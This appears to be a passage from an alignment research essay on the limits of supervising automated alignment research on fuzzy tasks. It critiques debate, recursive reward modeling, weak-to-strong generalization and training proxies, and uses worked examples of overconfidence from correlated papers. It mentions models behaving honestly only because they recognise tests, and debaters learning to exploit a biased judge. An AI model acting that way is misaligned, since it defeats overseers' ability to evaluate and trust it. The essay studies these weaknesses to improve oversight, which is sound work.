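A reply to Bowkis and colleagues drew a parallel with the pricing of complex loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had used data from years when house prices only rose to estimate how defaults were correlated. Their models fitted that data, but all failed together when prices fell.

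AI could make this problem worse, because research by copies of one model may contain the same mistakes. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026) suggests having models replicate their most interesting results many times. That would catch accidents, but replications that share a method and an assumption only move the assessor further down the table.

Another reply to Bowkis and colleagues was that people will trust AI research less. On this view, the main harm is lost productivity, since millions of AI papers would move opinion only as much as thousands of human ones. Whether this prevents overconfidence depends on how people discount the papers. A fixed discount per paper isn't enough if the number of papers keeps growing. Suppose a wary reader lets each reassuring paper reduce the odds of danger by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2. After ten papers, the reader estimates the risk at 6.8%,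 fairly close to the correct 9.2%. After 20 papers, the estimate is 0.5%, when it should still be 9.1%.

Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another, as possibly helpful. But people can draw only the dependencies they have noticed, and comparing papers in pairs doesn't reveal all of them. As an analogy, if someone tosses two coins and sets a third to heads when they match and tails when they don't, any two of the three coins are independent, but those two together determine the remaining one.

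Existing debate protocols don't solve this. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* assumes that everyone starts by accepting a simple rule for combining sub-answers. If the rule treats the ten papers as independent, Alice can reach a false conclusion from ten true sub-claims, and Bob has no false one to pick. Low fractional block sensitivity doesn't help either. It means many sub-claims must be wrong before the verdict changes, but one false assumption can undermine all ten papers at once, and a judge who shares that assumption will approve each of them.

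Bob could do better if the rules let him dispute the combination. He could point out that all ten papers rely on the same assumption, and the judge could confirm this from their methods sections. The debate would then have revealed a valuable fact, but the judge would still have to decide how likely the assumption is to be false, which is what the two experts disagreed about.

### A training proxy that nobody can validate

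Instead of splitting the task, developers can train on an easier one and rely on generalization. Bowkis and colleagues call the easier task a *training proxy*. Suppose the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. A possible proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since developers can score those predictions.

The proxy's value depends on the quality of the tests. If models behave honestly in the tests because they recognise them as tests, an agent could predict every result correctly and learn little about honesty elsewhere. To find out whether skill at predicting results carries over to designing experiments, developers would have to score the experiments the agent designs, which they already couldn't do. Performance gap recovered (PGR) has the same limitation, because calculating it requires correct answers, and the automated researchers'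 score of 0.97 relied on them.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. The first is to understand generalization well enough to predict when it will work. Carlsmith makes the related point that people often accept a colleague's work partly because they have reason to think the colleague is honestly trying to do good research. Evidence about a model's training, its behavior elsewhere and its internals might provide a similar reason to trust its work. The second solution is to use scalable oversight to evaluate the true task, but then generalization depends on the methods it was supposed to replace.

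In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that his team made little progress on the second route, despite spending much of 2025 applying scalable oversight to hard fuzzy tasks. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks the team had labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help people reason about them add little.

Leike is optimistic anyway, because he thinks developers can automate a lot of alignment research without solving this. Many subfields already have measures of progress. In others, researchers could write a detailed list of criteria, train models against it and refine it whenever a model exploits a flaw in it. He also says that decisions based on research taste take only a very small fraction of his team's time. But the time a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance, since deciding that the evidence is good enough to release a system might take one meeting.

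Researchers can also build partial answer keys. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks on which expert opinion can stand in for the truth, as well as research projects that finished after a model's training data ends, so that people know the results but the model does not. *Benchmarking real work* proposes that software engineers grade AI attempts at jobs they have just done themselves, which takes much less effort than grading unfamiliar work.

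Leike described another approach in his 2024 talk. Researchers deliberately add a flaw to a piece of work, so the new version is almost certainly worse than the original, even if nobody can say how good the original was. He cautioned that it is hard to make such flaws look natural. He also expects developers to run out of experts who can provide better labels. These methods can therefore show that an oversight technique helps with disputes that experts can settle, but not that it helps with those that divide experts.

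Correlated evidence is easier to test. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another, with AI help, tries to find them. Researchers could extend this by planting the same flaw in ten reports, such as a corrupted dataset that they all use, and ten unrelated flaws in another set. Non-experts would then estimate how likely each set's overall conclusion is to be right, with and without debate. If debate helped them find the unrelated flaws but left them just as overconfident about the set with the shared flaw, it would have improved their checking of individual reports but not their judgement of the overall conclusion.

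### The three proposals without an agreed standard

Debate works on the holiday question because the traveller's preference is the standard. The debaters only have to point out things the traveller has overlooked, such as the passport. When the standard is a fact that the judge can't reliably assess, the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie is hard to apply. For example, neither debater may be able to prove or refute the claim that an experiment is highly relevant. If the judge has a consistent bias, debaters trained against that judge will learn to exploit it. Debaters can still expose factual errors and shared assumptions, which may remove much of the disagreement. Sometimes the right conclusion would be that the answer depends on one unsettled assumption, but the original game doesn't allow that conclusion because the judge has to pick a winner.

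Recursive reward modeling also works for tasks where users recognise what they want. A reader can prefer one draft of a novel without a theory of literature, and assistants can point out a plot hole the reader missed. It is much less clear that evaluating a safety assessment is easier than producing one. Most of the work is weighing the evidence, and anyone who checks the assessment has to weigh it again. Assistants could reduce the reading and list the assumptions that several papers share. But to train an assistant to weigh the evidence well, the user has to recognise when it has done so. If the user is consistently too trusting, the assistants may learn to be too trusting as well.

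Weak-to-strong generalization depends on the supervisor's mistakes being harder to learn than the truth, but a systematic mistake, such as always overrating tidy experiments, is often easy to learn. The strong model must also have learned the answer already. It probably has for the picture of the bus. On a question that divides experts, it may have learned what each camp would conclude without learning which is right. In the 2023 experiments, the method did poorly on the fuzziest of the three kinds of task, predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. This at most suggests that fuzziness was the cause, since the tasks differed in other ways.

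The method could still succeed on a particular fuzzy task if the model knows how to weigh the evidence and the flawed labels are enough to elicit that knowledge. But developers would have no score to confirm whether it had succeeded. They would have to infer this from the model's training, internal workings and record on other tasks, and combining that evidence is another fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.
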